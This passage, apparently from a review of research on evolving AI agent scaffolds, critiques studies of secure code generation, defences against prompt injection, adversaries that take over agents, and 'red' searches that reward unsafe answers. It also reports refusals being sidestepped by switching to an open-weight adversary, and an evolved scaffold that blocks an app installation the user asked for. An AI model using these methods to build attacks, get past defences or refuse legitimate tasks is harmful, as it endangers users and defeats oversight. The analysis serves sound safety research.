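Rewarding security alone made more programs secure, but the joint rate stayed at the seed's level. Combining the two separately evolved scaffolds produced fewer working programs than the seed did, and a lower joint rate than searching for functionality alone.

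The hard constraint left security at 60.0%, one task above the seed, because it gave no credit for security beyond its limit. A limit of 80% would have favored more secure designs for longer, though it might have rejected every early design.

Limiting how far functionality can fall instead, as Wang and colleagues do with usefulness, avoids this stall. *PRECEPT* (Guo, Patir and colleagues, 2026) evolved a library of coding principles from an agent's own security failures. It kept a revision only if the code was more secure in fresh runs and functionality stayed within a small tolerance of the original agent's. Across three coding agents, the share of programs that both worked and were secure rose by 8.9 to 11.6 points. No agent wrote working code less often than before, and security kept improving over successive steps.

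The three best rules in the table are closer than their security scores suggest. For all three, the joint rate equals the share of working programs, so every working program was also secure, and more security could not have raised the joint rate. The full method wrote 28 secure programs but only 23 working ones, so five of its secure programs did not work.

Its lead over the weighted sum is two tasks out of 30. If it solved everything the weighted sum solved plus those two, the rules differed on only two tasks. Two random differences would favor the same rule half the time, so this lead is poor evidence that one rule is better. Its lead over the seed is nine tasks, which chance is much less likely to explain. But every search had selected its scaffold on these same tasks, which may have inflated all the scores except the seed's.

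Yu and colleagues wrote the alternating, weighted and constrained versions inside their own framework. This holds the other parts of the method constant, but the framework was designed for the Tchebycheff rule. The functionality-only row has the same figures as the Meta-Harness run described earlier, so the single-goal searches may have used a different program from the rest.

### How much the combining rule contributes

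Yu and colleagues added the three features that distinguish the full method from a simple search one at a time. On the search tasks, joint evolution under the Tchebycheff rule raised the joint rate from 46.7% to 63.3%. Confining edits to one kind of component raised it to 66.7%, and planning a workflow for each task raised it to 76.7%.

They also compare the 63.3% with the weighted sum's 70.0% and conclude that the rule by itself is not the source of their advantage. This comparison puts their rule at a disadvantage, because by their account the weighted-sum search had the confined edits and the planning, while the 63.3% run had neither. With everything else equal, the rule raises the result from 70.0% to 76.7%, a difference of two tasks, which is better evidence for the same conclusion.

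The planning step matters more on held-out tasks. Yu and colleagues tested several versions on 60 SecRepoBench tasks that the search had not used:

| What the search could change | Both working and secure |
|---|---|
| The whole scaffold, rewritten at once | 35.0% |
| Tools only | 40.0% |
| Skills and control logic only | 48.3% |
| Tools, skills and control logic | 58.3% |
| The same, with a workflow planned for each task | 76.7% |

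Planning added 18.4 points here, or 11 tasks. The first row is harder to interpret because the same figures appear elsewhere in the paper for a run without execution feedback. The low score may come from the missing feedback as well as from rewriting everything at once.

On BaxBench, Yu and colleagues ran one evolved scaffold with and without planning. Planning raised the joint rate by 10.7 points, or three tasks, and used 8% more tokens than a fixed sequence of steps. But the evolved scaffold with planning used about 63,000 tokens per task, compared with 32,000 for the seed. Some of its advantage over the seed may come from using more tokens. A useful control would give the seed the same number of tokens, with the extra used for a second attempt or a review.

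A person could also have designed much of what the search found. The best SecRepoBench scaffold compiles and starts the code to check it, adds a pass that looks for particular types of vulnerability, and keeps the last working version in case a review breaks the code. Harmony Harness reached an average joint rate of 76.7% on the benchmark. Two general coding scaffolds without this design scored lower, with SWE-agent reaching 44.4% using Claude Opus and an evolved version of Terminus-2 reaching 55.6% using Gemini. A hand-written scaffold with the same security pass would be a stronger baseline.

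### Unfamiliar tasks and new benchmarks

Held-out tasks give the best evidence for the method as a whole. The table shows joint rates as percentages. The comparison methods, Meta-Harness and the Darwin Gödel Machine, ran from their released code, with both goals rewarded. Only the familiar tasks have the same kinds of flaw as the search tasks.

| Scaffold | SecRepoBench, familiar | SecRepoBench, unfamiliar | BaxBench, familiar | BaxBench, unfamiliar |
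|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed | 50.0 | 36.7 | 42.9 | 42.9 |
| Meta-Harness | 56.7 | 43.3 | 53.6 | 42.9 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 53.3 | 33.3 | 50.0 | 39.3 |
| Harmony Harness | 86.7 | 66.7 | 62.4 | 53.6 |

On SecRepoBench, Harmony Harness gained 11 tasks out of 30 over the seed on the familiar set and nine on the unfamiliar set. Gains of that size are unlikely to be luck. On BaxBench, the gain on unfamiliar tasks was three out of 28, which could well be noise.

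Yu and colleagues also work out how much of each security gain survives on unfamiliar tasks. On SecRepoBench, security rose by 36.6 points on the search tasks and by 20.0 on the unfamiliar ones:

20.0 / 36.6 ≈ 55%

On BaxBench, Harmony Harness kept 50% of its gain when moved to unfamiliar tasks. Rivals that rewarded security kept between 0% and 34%. These percentages are imprecise because they rest on few programs. Each rival gained at most one secure program on the unfamiliar tasks, while Harmony Harness gained six on SecRepoBench and three on BaxBench. Among the rivals, the Darwin Gödel Machine plausibly did poorly because it wrote the specific bugs from the search tasks into its scaffolds.

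In a harder test, scaffolds run on the benchmark they did not evolve on, using only their general parts. The scaffold evolved on SecRepoBench raised the joint rate on BaxBench from the seed's 42.9% to 57.1%, and the one evolved on BaxBench raised the rate on SecRepoBench from 46.7% to 70.0%. Meta-Harness's scaffolds scored below the seed on both, with 39.3% on BaxBench and 36.7% on SecRepoBench.

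The 70.0% is more impressive because that scaffold had evolved on web applications, yet it did as well on these C and C++ tasks as the weighted-sum scaffold that had evolved on them. Selection could not have inflated its score, because its search never used those tasks. Much of what the search found therefore seems to be general.

The last transfer test uses a different form of task, from *CWEval* (Peng, Cui and colleagues, 2025). The agent writes a single function from a description, and the benchmark runs the code to check function and security. Yu and colleagues compared their BaxBench scaffold with a single attempt through Claude Code, an existing coding scaffold. Security rose from 73.9% to 89.4%, while functionality fell from 91.9% to 89.9%. The joint rate, the share of programs that were both functional and secure, rose by 14.3 points. Subtracting the joint rate from functionality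 gives the share of programs that worked but were exploitable, which fell from 18.8% to 2.5%.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of evolution, because the search didn't start from Claude Code. Yu and colleagues report 357 instances, but *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (2026) lists only 119 tasks in the benchmark, exactly a third as many, so the instances are probably three runs of the same tasks. The security gain is large enough to exceed the noise even with a sample of 119. The two-point loss of functionality is within the noise at either sample size, although functionality fell in three of the five programming languages.

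### Do working code and secure code conflict?

The search found a narrow front, which suggests that the two goals did not conflict strongly. A strong conflict should have produced a wide front, with working but exploitable code at one end and secure but broken code at the other. In a run with only the Tchebycheff rule, the front after two generations had one scaffold at 70.0% working and 70.0% secure, and another at 56.7% and 76.7%. In the third generation, a new scaffold reached 70.0% and 76.7% and dominated both. On held-out tasks from the familiar set, the run left two undominated scaffolds, each ahead by one task on one goal. A separate run on BaxBench ended the same way on its search tasks.

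The size of the functionality gain in that run is uncertain. The paper reports the seed's functionality as 56.7% there but as 66.7% in the main comparison on the same set of tasks, so the gain was either 13.3 or 3.3 points. Security rose by 20.0 points whichever seed figures are used.

Shen and colleagues found a similar pattern without any evolution. When they put language models inside existing coding scaffolds, both correctness and security rose in all 15 combinations compared with the same models working alone, by an average of 18.3 and 14.5 points respectively. Shared gains make sense for weak starting points, because a step that compiles and runs the code can help a model write something that works and also give it a chance to notice a crash that an attacker could exploit. These gains may run out as scaffolds improve, and the two goals could then conflict more sharply.

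Measures aimed only at security conflict more with functionality. When Vero and colleagues told models exactly which vulnerabilities to avoid, more programs passed both tests, but the number of working programs usually fell. In *A.S.E 2.0* (2026), a short security reminder raised the secure pass rate by 1.3 points but lowered functionality by 1.8 points because some programs began to reject harmless input. In one case from *Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation* (2026), a model retrieved security advice before writing code to read a list of preferred languages. In four of five attempts, the code was secure but rejected valid lists.

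Changing the model itself also gives mixed results. *Understanding and Improving Model Editing for Secure Code Generation* (2026) reports that edits to a model's weights often made its code more secure but less likely to be correct. *Security-by-Design for LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) steered models' internal activity towards security, which improved both security and functionality in general models such as Llama 3 but usually reduced functionality in models specialised for code.

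Some apparent conflicts come from poor advice. In *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation*, Lunghi, Djire and colleagues (2026) passed warnings from an automatic code checker to models as they wrote BaxBench applications. The most common warning was against a network setting that the task required. The models removed the setting in 79 of 83 cases, although their instructions put the task first. That typically made the application unreachable, so the functional tests failed. The attacks failed too, which improved the security score without making the code safer.

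In several of these cases, functionality suffers because the code blocks too much. Guo and colleagues address this by requiring each principle to specify where it applies, what must hold there and what the code must still allow. Harmony Harness's tests have a similar effect because a scaffold that blocks legitimate input loses functional points on the same task. In secure coding, then, the conflict between security and functionality seems to depend heavily on whether the search accounts for functionality lost to excessive caution. Yu and colleagues expect the trade-off to matter more in other settings, such as prompt injection and security fixes that break older software, but they test neither.

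## Searches against attackers that adapt

The exploits in a secure-coding benchmark stay the same throughout a search, but someone attacking a deployed agent can study its defences and change the attack. A search that uses only fixed attacks may produce scaffolds that block those attacks but not new ones. For example, if every hostile email in a test opened with the same phrase, a scaffold that deleted any text containing the phrase would get a perfect score, but an attacker could get past it by rewording one line.

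A large test can also contain less variety than its size suggests. AgentDyn, the main prompt-injection test Wang and colleagues used, has 560 attacked cases, all made by pairing 60 user tasks with 28 attacker goals. In some runs, a program rejected any scaffold whose code contained benchmark identifiers or copied attack text. This check rules out crude memorising, but it would not catch a rule that happens to suit the style of these attacks.

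### Results on fixed attacks

*SHE* (Qu, Mao and colleagues, 2026) lets a designer model edit four parts of a scaffold: its standing instructions, a bank of safety rules, a policy on tool use, and a memory of failures that repeated edits had not fixed. In each round, the designer reads the failed runs, decides which part caused them and edits it. The program keeps the edit only if safety rises and task success does not fall.

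The search used 15 tasks from Agent-SafetyBench, a set of risky situations for agents with tools. Each task ran without an attack and under each of five kinds of attack, and the program repeated every run. Qu and colleagues then tested the result on 185 other tasks under the same five kinds of attack. DeepSeek-V3.2 was the base model. All figures are percentages.

| Scaffold | Attack success | Task success under attack | Unsafe behaviour without an attack |
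|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 34.6 | 38.7 | 42.9 |
| SafeHarness, an existing defence | 17.1 | 31.6 | 42.8 |
| SHE before evolution | 8.6 | 33.5 | 25.7 |
| SHE after evolution | 5.5 | 47.6 | 19.8 |

The hand-written seed lowered attack success by 26 points. The search lowered it by only about three points, but raised task success by 14.

GPT-5.5 was both the designer model and the judge in this test, so some edits may score well partly because they suit that particular judge. AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful user requests, provides better evidence because the search never used it and a different model judged the results. The harm score on AgentHarm fell from 19.8% for the seed scaffold to 9.8% for the evolved one.

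One evolved rule shows how a search can build a benchmark's definition of safety into a scaffold. The benchmark counts installing an app on the user's behalf as unsafe. When a user asks the agent to download the best note-taking app, the evolved scaffold therefore recommends apps but blocks the installation, which some users would consider a failure to do the task.

*AutoRAS* (Yue, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) also uses fixed attacks, but it trains a small network to write a new design for each question. The network produces a sequence of symbols, such as "filter the input" or "reason step by step", and a program turns the sequence into a scaffold. The reward is a weighted sum of correct answers, resistance to attack, internal reliability and low cost. The network learns to produce each design with a probability proportional to its reward, so several good designs can coexist, as in MAP-Elites.

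The attacks insert short, fixed prompts into a random half of the agents, for instance to make them argue for a wrong answer. The evaluation measures whether the system still answers correctly, so it provides little evidence about harmful actions. With GPT-4o-mini as the base model, the system's average accuracy over four tests fell 2.13 points under attack, from 74.27% to 72.14%. AFlow and MaAS, which were designed without considering attacks, lost 14.26 and 18.43 points.

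Some of these test sets are very small. AutoRAS's loss amounts to one question out of 153 on MMLU, one out of 80 on a question-answering test and one out of 24 on a programming test. Only the maths test, where AutoRAS lost 12 correct answers out of 486 problems, gives a precise figure. Accuracy fell a little further under stronger attacks that were also fixed but had not been used in training. On the question-answering test, it was 85.0% under these attacks and 88.75% under the original ones.

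Accurate diagnosis accounts for only a small part of the benefit AutoRAS gets from written feedback about failures. Yue and colleagues credit this feedback for the system's success, because without it the number of correct answers on MMLU under attack dropped from 126 to 110. But when they replaced it with randomly chosen complaints, the system still got 122 right. Random complaints may help simply because they prompt the network to add safety steps.

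It is also unclear how the attacks reached protected agents. One published log marks an agent as "targeted but protected by defense", and that agent's recorded prompt contains no hostile text. If the program withheld the attack because a safety step was present, the result partly reflects the test's rules.

### A designer and an adversary

Nöther and colleagues treat the design problem as a Stackelberg game, in which a leader commits to a move and a follower replies after seeing it. The designer model leads with a system of agents, and the adversary model replies by taking over whichever agent lets it do the most damage. The designer's goal is

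max over a of [ q(a) + η · min over b in B(a) of s(b) ]

where q(a) is the average quality of design a without an attack, η is the weight on safety, B(a) contains every version of a with one agent taken over, and s(b) is the average safety of such a version.

The inner minimum measures a design's safety by the worst takeover instead of the average one. Suppose design X scores 5 for safety against nine possible takeovers and 1 against a tenth, while design Y scores 3 against all ten. X has the better average, 4.6 to 3, but the leader-follower rule selects Y because an attacker who has seen X would choose the tenth takeover.

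GPT-5.1 was the designer model and Llama-3.3-70B the base model. Nöther and colleagues used Qwen3-32B as the adversary because they ran into refusals when choosing a model for that role. In each of 25 generations, the designer revised an earlier system after reading the most damaging attacks on it. The new system first ran ten times without an attack, and then the adversary made 25 attempts to attack it.

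Nöther and colleagues ran the search in six simulated environments, four from the BAD-ACTS benchmark and two from AgentDojo. The starting systems already had two common defences, which limit each agent to the tools it needs and filter the tools by task. The table gives the judge model's safety scores, from one to five, in the BAD-ACTS environments. Each score is the average of the five least safe results out of 25.

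| Environment | Start, no attack | Start, attacked | After the search, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel planning | 4.89 | 1.66 | 3.81 |
| Personal assistant | 4.31 | 1.53 | 3.75 |
| Financial articles | 4.29 | 2.46 | 4.26 |
| Code generation | 4.65 | 3.20 | 4.63 |

Quality held steady in travel planning and rose in the other three environments. The search cost $72.15 in OpenAI model fees, but each BAD-ACTS environment took two to five days on a machine with two large graphics processors.

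Nöther and colleagues also ran the search without the adversary, rewarding quality alone. The full search produced much safer systems in every environment, with little or no loss of quality, so feedback about attacks helped. The comparison doesn't show whether the attacks had to adapt, because no run got the same amount of feedback from a fixed set of attacks.

The evolved systems rely heavily on approval. Often one agent must order an action, a second draft it and a third approve it, so a compromised agent cannot complete it alone. The agents also watch each other and try to repair damage, so if one sends spam, others may send an apology. The judge rates the whole episode, so an apology might raise the safety score even though the spam went out.

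Adding reviewers also reduces the adversary's share of the system, because the adversary always controls exactly one agent. In a real deployment, each extra reviewer is another agent that could fail or be compromised, and the score doesn't measure that risk.

### Other adversaries

A system that does well against the adversary from its own search could still do badly against others, so Nöther and colleagues ran two further tests. In the targeted test, the adversary has to make a particular agent take a particular action, and a program checks whether this happened. In the injection test, the attacker controls what a tool returns but does not directly control any agent. The figures are attack success rates in per cent. "Guardians" are separate agents that intercept messages and actions and stop the run if they detect something malicious.

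| Environment | Targeted: start | Targeted: guardians | Targeted: MaMa | Injection: start | Injection: guardians | Injection: MaMa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travel planning | 56.5 | 52.4 | 17.0 | 21.1 | 10.2 | 0.7 |
| Personal assistant | 39.5 | 30.6 | 15.0 | 46.3 | 29.9 | 24.5 |
| Financial articles | 9.0 | 5.6 | 5.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Code generation | 46.7 | 44.8 | 24.8 | 10.3 | 9.4 | 9.7 |

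The targeted results are strong evidence that the defences generalise, because both the attacker's goal and the scoring method changed. The injection results are mixed. MaMa nearly eliminated successful injections in travel planning but made no clear difference in code generation, where a simple instruction to treat marked text as data did slightly better, at 7.9%. The financial environment does not test resistance to injection, because its agents call tools only at the end of an episode.

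The systems also kept most of their safety when Nöther and colleagues changed the models. With Gemma3-27B as the adversary, scores ranged from 3.86 to 4.26. Most systems withstood an adversary that controlled up to three agents, but safety often dropped steeply beyond that, when the adversary could control more than half of the agents.

Searching against a stronger adversary lowered quality considerably. When the search allowed three compromised agents instead of one, quality fell in all four environments, from 3.4 to 1.5 for the personal assistant. Nöther and colleagues conclude that such searches produce safer systems, but the safety score rose in two environments and fell in two. If each score comes from a test with as many compromised agents as the search allowed, keeping safety roughly level would still be an achievement.

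### Which scaffolds may have descendants

Wang and colleagues search for attacks and defences in separate stages. They first evolve scaffolds against the fixed benchmark, then evolve attacks against the better scaffolds, and finally resume the scaffold search with the new attacks added as tests. In all three stages, one GPT-5 instance reads the records of earlier runs and writes a diagnosis, and another writes the code or the attack.

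A scaffold can be a parent only if it keeps at least 80% of the original's successes on each of three measures of usefulness. The original completed 27 of 60 ordinary tasks, so a parent needs at least 22. It completed 202 of 560 tasks under attack, so a parent needs at least 162. For the third measure, the test program gives the agent each of the 28 attacker goals as an honest request from the user. The original carried out all 28, so a parent needs at least 23. This rules out scaffolds that resist attacks only because they can no longer perform those actions.

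For the scaffolds that pass, the search draws random values from Beta distributions and picks parents from the Pareto front of those values, which allows for luck in the scores. The table works through one draw each for the original scaffold and the evolved one that Wang and colleagues selected, using real counts but invented drawn values.

| Measure | Original | Distribution | Draw | Selected | Distribution | Draw |
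|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks resisted | 278/560 | Beta(279, 283) | 0.49 | 543/560 | Beta(544, 18) | 0.97 |
| Tasks done under attack | 202/560 | Beta(203, 359) | 0.37 | 219/560 | Beta(220, 342) | 0.40 |
| Ordinary tasks done | 27/60 | Beta(28, 34) | 0.42 | 28/60 | Beta(29, 33) | 0.50 |
| Attacker goals done as honest requests | 28/28 | Beta(29, 1) | 0.98 | 25/28 | Beta(26, 4) | 0.88 |

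The selected scaffold leads on three measures, but the original leads on the last, so neither dominates. If no other design dominates them, both are on the front and have the same chance of becoming the parent. This outcome is typical because the selected scaffold draws the higher value on the last measure only about 6% of the time. It can therefore seldom remove the original from the front, even though the original lets half of all attacks through. The rule preserves variety, but it also means that some proposals are based on unsafe parents.

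It still did better than two simpler rules. Wang and colleagues ran three searches of 128 proposals each from the original scaffold, without adaptive attacks.

| How the search chose parents | Lowest attack success | Scaffolds that met the usefulness floor |
|---|---|---|
| Pareto front from random draws | 9.3% | 33 |
| Any qualifying scaffold, at random | 19.1% | 45 |
| A single line of descent | 28.0% | 63 |

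The single line produced the most useful but least safe scaffolds. It could not go back after a bad change, and its last scaffold let 44.1% of attacks through. The differences are large, though each figure appears to come from a single run.

After all three stages, attack success with GPT-4o-mini as the base model fell from 50.4% to 3.0%, while task success under attack rose from 36.1% to 39.1%. Several hand-written defences stopped slightly more attacks but completed far fewer tasks. ActGuard, which audits each action before the agent takes it, let 14 attacks through and completed 147 tasks, while the evolved scaffold let 17 through and completed 219. The comparison is biased towards the evolved scaffold, because its search used these same 560 cases.

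Usefulness fell in some tests. On Agent-SafetyBench, with the small model Qwen2.5-7B, the share of unsafe responses fell from 82.6% to 62.0%, but helpfulness also fell, from 54.8% to 48.3%. The scaffold still met the 80% rule because it kept 88% of the original's helpfulness. These figures are not comparable with the much lower ones from Qu and colleagues, who used a stronger base model, a tenth of the tasks and different attacks.

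### What adaptive attacks added

The attack search starts from cases where a scaffold completed the user's task and resisted the benchmark's own attack. It rewrites only the hostile text that the agent reads. A new attack succeeds if it achieves the attacker's goal and the agent still completes the user's task. An attacker could run the same kind of search against a real product.

On AgentDyn, the search produced 82 such attacks. When Wang and colleagues replayed them, 70 succeeded against the original scaffold and between 54 and 66 against each of three evolved ones, though some of the attacks may have originally targeted those scaffolds. Forty-three attacks succeeded against all four scaffolds.

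Wang and colleagues tested whether these adaptive attacks improve the defence by continuing the scaffold search twice from the same point, once with the attacks and once without. The two searches produced 37 and 38 useful scaffolds. Four of those from the search with adaptive attacks let through at most 32 of the 560 benchmark attacks, compared with one from the other search.

That evidence is encouraging but weak. If adaptive attacks made no difference and the scaffolds were independent, a split at least this favourable would occur about 17% of the time. Wang and colleagues also report a much larger gap. Among scaffolds at least as useful as their selected one on all three measures, the best one found with adaptive feedback let through 17 attacks, and the best one found without it let through 146. But the selected scaffold also let through 17, so it probably came from the adaptive search.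 If so, its own scores were the thresholds for the comparison, and scaffolds from the other search had to match its particular combination of strengths to be included.

Another control replaced the adaptive attacks with an equal number produced by fixed rules. Both searches reached 3.0% on the benchmark, although the scaffold from the adaptive search was more useful. The adaptive search also did better on the adaptive attacks, as expected, since it had used them for selection. Much of the benefit may therefore come from having more varied attacks, however they are produced.

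The clearest evidence that fixed tests overstate how well a defence works comes from a change of base model. Wang and colleagues took scaffolds evolved with GPT-4o-mini and ran them on Qwen3.5-35B without further search.

| Scaffold on Qwen3.5-35B | Benchmark attacks that succeeded | Adaptive attacks that succeeded | Tasks done under benchmark attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 180/560 (32.1%) | 58/82 (71%) | 341/560 |
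| Evolved | 5/560 (0.9%) | 15/82 (18%) | 355/560 |
| ROPE | 25/560 (4.5%) | 3/82 (4%) | 258/560 |

The evolved scaffold transferred well, allowing fewer successful attacks of both kinds and completing slightly more tasks. But adaptive attacks succeeded against it about 20 times as often as the benchmark attacks did. The adaptive attacks were not new to the search, and Wang and colleagues do not present them as a held-out test.

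ROPE, a hand-written defence, let through fewer adaptive attacks than the evolved scaffold. It allows a sensitive action only if the details, such as a payment's recipient, come from a source that the user trusts. Rewording an email does not change where an account number came from, which may explain this result. The comparison also favoured ROPE because no attack in the set targeted it. ROPE completed about 100 fewer tasks under the benchmark attacks.

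### What "robust" means when the attacker is a limited search

The formula that Nöther and colleagues start from assumes that the adversary finds the worst possible attack, but a real adversary finds only the worst of the attacks it tries. Even if every attack is judged correctly, the true minimum safety score can be lower than the measured one but never higher, so the score measured under attack is an optimistic estimate of worst-case safety.

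The number of attempts matters a great deal. Suppose each attempt has a 5% chance of finding a serious weakness and the attempts are independent. The chance that 25 attempts all miss it is

0.95²⁵ ≈ 0.28

An attacker who makes 200 attempts would almost certainly find it. Nöther and colleagues report that going beyond 25 attempts seldom uncovered more damaging attacks, which suggests that their adversary could find little more by then. A different adversary might have found more. When they compared adversary models on travel planning, the five strongest attacks lowered safety to 2.2 with Gemma3-27B, 3.9 with GPT-5-mini and only 4.84 with Mistral-7B. A team that tested with Mistral-7B alone would have concluded that the system had almost no safety problems.

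Averaging over the five strongest attacks can also hide a severe failure. If four runs are rated 5 and one is rated 1, the average is 4.2, close to the 4.26 of the evolved system for financial articles. For an agent that can move money, the worst result may matter more than the average.

The attacker must also be able to respond to the finished design. Nöther and colleagues' adversary mounts a new attack on each new system. Wang and colleagues ran only one round of attack search, so their final scaffolds were tested against attacks written for earlier ones. The 3.0% figure comes from a fixed set of attacks, even though adaptive attacks helped shape the search.

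Anyone who calls a scaffold robust therefore needs to specify what the attacker controls, which model writes the attacks, how many attempts the attacker gets and whether it can see the finished scaffold. Yue and colleagues do part of this by limiting their claim to the kinds of attack they tested. A stronger test would give a new adversary the final scaffold's code and report how often it succeeds after 10, 100 and 1,000 attempts. If the success rate were still rising at 1,000 attempts, a low rate after 25 would be weak evidence that the scaffold could withstand an attacker who makes many more.

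## Searches rewarded for unsafe behaviour, and the risk of misuse

An attacker who wants an agent to misbehave usually changes what the agent reads. A search can change the agent instead, by keeping the scaffolds on which attacks succeed most often. Rosser and Foerster ran one such search, which they call "red" mode.

The search measured task success on DROP, the reading test. The second objective was a harm score from 0 to 100, which used the jailbreak prompts from the blue runs but gave scaffolds points for unsafe answers instead of safe ones. The search ran for ten generations, half as many as a blue run, and made about 100 new scaffolds for about $115.

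The designer model's prompts did not ask for unsafe scaffolds, and its mutation instructions did not include the seven about safety. The harm score affected only the choice of parents. If two scaffolds in a group were equally good at reading, only the one that gave more unsafe answers could become a parent. The red run therefore isolates the effect of selection better than the blue runs, where the safety instructions pushed some designs towards safety regardless of their scores.

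### What kind of mistake the run models

Rosser and Foerster wanted to model someone who uses scaffolds to improve task performance and unknowingly exposes weaknesses in the base model. Their capability-only runs fit that description better than the red run does, because they model a developer who ignores safety. Safety showed no decline in those runs. In the red run, the reward favours unsafe answers, so it models a developer whose reward is wrong.

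A search could end up rewarding unsafe behaviour because of a reversed sign in the scoring code, but a more likely cause is a reward for never refusing. For example, a company might get complaints that its agent refuses reasonable requests, and start a search that rewards scaffolds for completing every request in a test set. If some of those requests are harmful, each justified refusal would lower a scaffold's score, much as in the red run, but the company would see only that its agent had become more helpful.

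### Were unsafe scaffolds easier to find?

The table shows the results on 250 held-out samples, with 95% intervals.

| Scaffold | Reading score | Harm score |
|---|---|---|
| Seed: single call | 68.2 ± 4.7 | 76.8 ± 4.8 |
| Seed: vote | 69.6 ± 4.8 | 70.8 ± 6.0 |
| Seed: revises its own draft | 62.6 ± 4.7 | 71.6 ± 5.2 |
| Seed: debate | 63.2 ± 4.8 | 56.0 ± 6.0 |
| Seed: general principles | 67.5 ± 4.5 | 58.0 ± 6.0 |
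| Seed: combines different answers | 74.9 ± 4.2 | 73.6 ± 5.2 |
| Seed: assigned roles | 73.1 ± 3.7 | 46.4 ± 6.0 |
| Evolved: most capable | 75.0 ± 4.1 | 26.0 ± 5.2 |
| Evolved: most harmful | 67.7 ± 4.7 | 81.6 ± 4.8 |

Rosser and Foerster conclude that unsafe scaffolds are easier to find than safe ones, because the most harmful evolved design beat every seed by at least 6.25% with half the generations. The percentage is relative to the most harmful seed, the single call:

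(81.6 − 76.8) / 76.8 = 6.25%

The gain is 4.8 points, and the margin of error on the difference is about 6.8 points if the two errors are independent, so chance could explain the whole gain. Reducing the margin to 4.8 points would require about 550 prompts per scaffold, which was feasible because SALAD-Bench has 5,000.

The comparison with the blue runs gives no evidence that unsafe scaffolds are easier to find than safe ones. On the same reading test, the blue search raised safety 45.2 points above the safest seed. The red search had less room to improve, because its most harmful seed was already only 23.2 points from the maximum, whereas the safest seed in the blue runs was 59.2 points from it. The red run closed 21% of its gap, and the three blue runs closed 76%, 74% and 14% of theirs. These figures don't prove that safe scaffolds are easier to find, because the blue runs also had more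 generations and explicit safety instructions. Even if the red run had closed more of its gap, a single run would be weak evidence that unsafe scaffolds are easier to find, given how much the blue runs differed from each other.

Rosser and Foerster also suggest that scaffolding may be more likely to weaken a base model's resistance to attack than to strengthen it, but their own table is evidence against this. Seven of the eight other scaffolds gave fewer unsafe answers than the single call, although some of those differences are small enough to be noise. The only scaffold that gave more was the one the search had selected for harm.

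The hypervolume rose by 0.030, or 5%, from 0.573 for the seeds to 0.603 for the evolved designs. Lowering the most harmful design's score by its margin of error, 4.8 points, would shrink the hypervolume by up to 0.677 × 0.048 ≈ 0.032, so the increase in hypervolume is as uncertain as the increase in harm.

### One seed with two very different scores

The red and blue experiments used the same seeds and the same kind of prompts. A seed's harm score should therefore be close to 100 minus its safety score.

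| Seed | Safety, blue experiment | Harm this implies | Harm, red experiment | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single call | 29.2 | 70.8 | 76.8 | +6.0 |
| Vote | 22.8 | 77.2 | 70.8 | −6.4 |
| Revises its own draft | 26.0 | 74.0 | 71.6 | −2.4 |
| Debate | 36.4 | 63.6 | 56.0 | −7.6 |
| General principles | 40.8 | 59.2 | 58.0 | −1.2 |
| Combines different answers | 25.8 | 74.2 | 73.6 | −0.6 |
| Assigned roles | 18.0 | 82.0 | 46.4 | −35.6 |

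Six of the seven seeds have scores that agree across the experiments to within the margin of error. The seventh, the scaffold with assigned roles, differs by 35.6 points, more than four times its margin. A copying error or a change to the seed's code between the experiments could explain the difference, but both explanations are guesses.

The error matters whichever figure is wrong. If the true harm score is about 82.0, the seed with assigned roles beats the most harmful evolved design on both measures, with 73.1 against 67.7 on reading and 82.0 against 81.6 on harm. The seeds' hypervolume would then be

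(0.749 − 0.731) × 0.736 + 0.731 × 0.820 ≈ 0.613

which is more than the 0.603 reported for the evolved designs. In that case the search found nothing worse than what it started with.

If the red figure of 46.4 is correct, the blue experiment's safety score for the same seed is wrong and should be 53.6. That would make the seed the safest of the seven and raise the baseline for the headline result. The average safety gain would fall from 79% to about 37%, and the design chosen from the GPQA run would be less safe than that seed. The capability-only experiment doesn't show which figure is correct, because its results include one unnamed seed with a safety score of 17.8 and another with 55.6.

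### Does capability hide vulnerability?

Second, Rosser and Foerster conclude from the red run that a scaffold can look just as capable as others while being less safe. They repeat this as the run's main lesson in the slides for their talk, which give the 81.6% figure without the seeds' scores beside it.

Their example is the most harmful design. It scored 67.7 on reading, about the same as the single call (68.2) but 7.2 points below the best seed, a gap slightly larger than the margin of error. A developer comparing scaffolds by reading score would therefore have had some reason not to choose it. The design is also hard to distinguish from the single call on either measure, so it's a poor example of a hidden danger that scaffolding introduced.

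The same table contains a much better example. The seed that combines different answers scored 74.9 on reading and the most capable evolved design scored 75.0, so task success gives no real reason to choose between them. On harm they scored 73.6 and 26.0, and one of them gave unsafe answers almost three times as often as the other.

So the data support a more general version of the claim, that a developer can infer little about safety from task success, in either direction. A search that rewarded harm produced a scaffold that did as well at reading as any seed and gave far fewer unsafe answers than any of them. This can happen under Pareto selection because the scaffold with the best reading score in a group is on the Pareto front however low its harm score. The low harm score may not reflect good judgement, though, since the red results include no test of helpfulness.

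### The argument that such searches invite misuse

Anyone who can search for safe scaffolds can also search for harmful ones. Whether this creates a serious risk of deliberate misuse depends on four premises:

- The objective is easy to reverse.
- The search is cheap.
- A designer model will cooperate.
- The scaffold that comes out gives an attacker something they did not already have.

Rosser and Foerster reversed the objective by changing only the scoring function, leaving the prompts and the search loop the same. The same change would work in most programs that read a safety score. *AgenticRed* (Yuan, Nöther and colleagues, 2026) goes further and describes a system that evolves agents for attack success alone.

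A reversed safety score does not measure what an attacker wants, because the judge model doesn't check whether a harmful answer is correct or usable. A scaffold could earn a high harm score with text that sounds dangerous but would help nobody, just as some blue designs scored well by refusing everything. Checking whether the answers would help an attacker requires someone with the relevant expertise. Success is easier to measure for agents that act in a simulated environment, where a program can often check whether the attacker's goal was reached.

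Cost is not much of a barrier to running these searches. The red run cost about $115, which almost anyone could afford. Searches over agents with tools cost more, since MaMa needed days of machine time for each environment, but a small group could still afford one. However, the red run's gain was too small to distinguish from luck, and it's unknown whether a longer run would have done better.

A search for unsafe scaffolds needs a designer model that cooperates, and refusals are the obvious obstacle. There is some evidence that they work, since they led Nöther and colleagues to switch to Qwen3-32B as their adversary. But the switch apparently hindered the researchers little. Qwen3-32B is an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run on their own machines, and in simulation it still found damaging attacks on the starting systems, including ones that sent large sums of money to a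 bank account or deleted all of a user's files.

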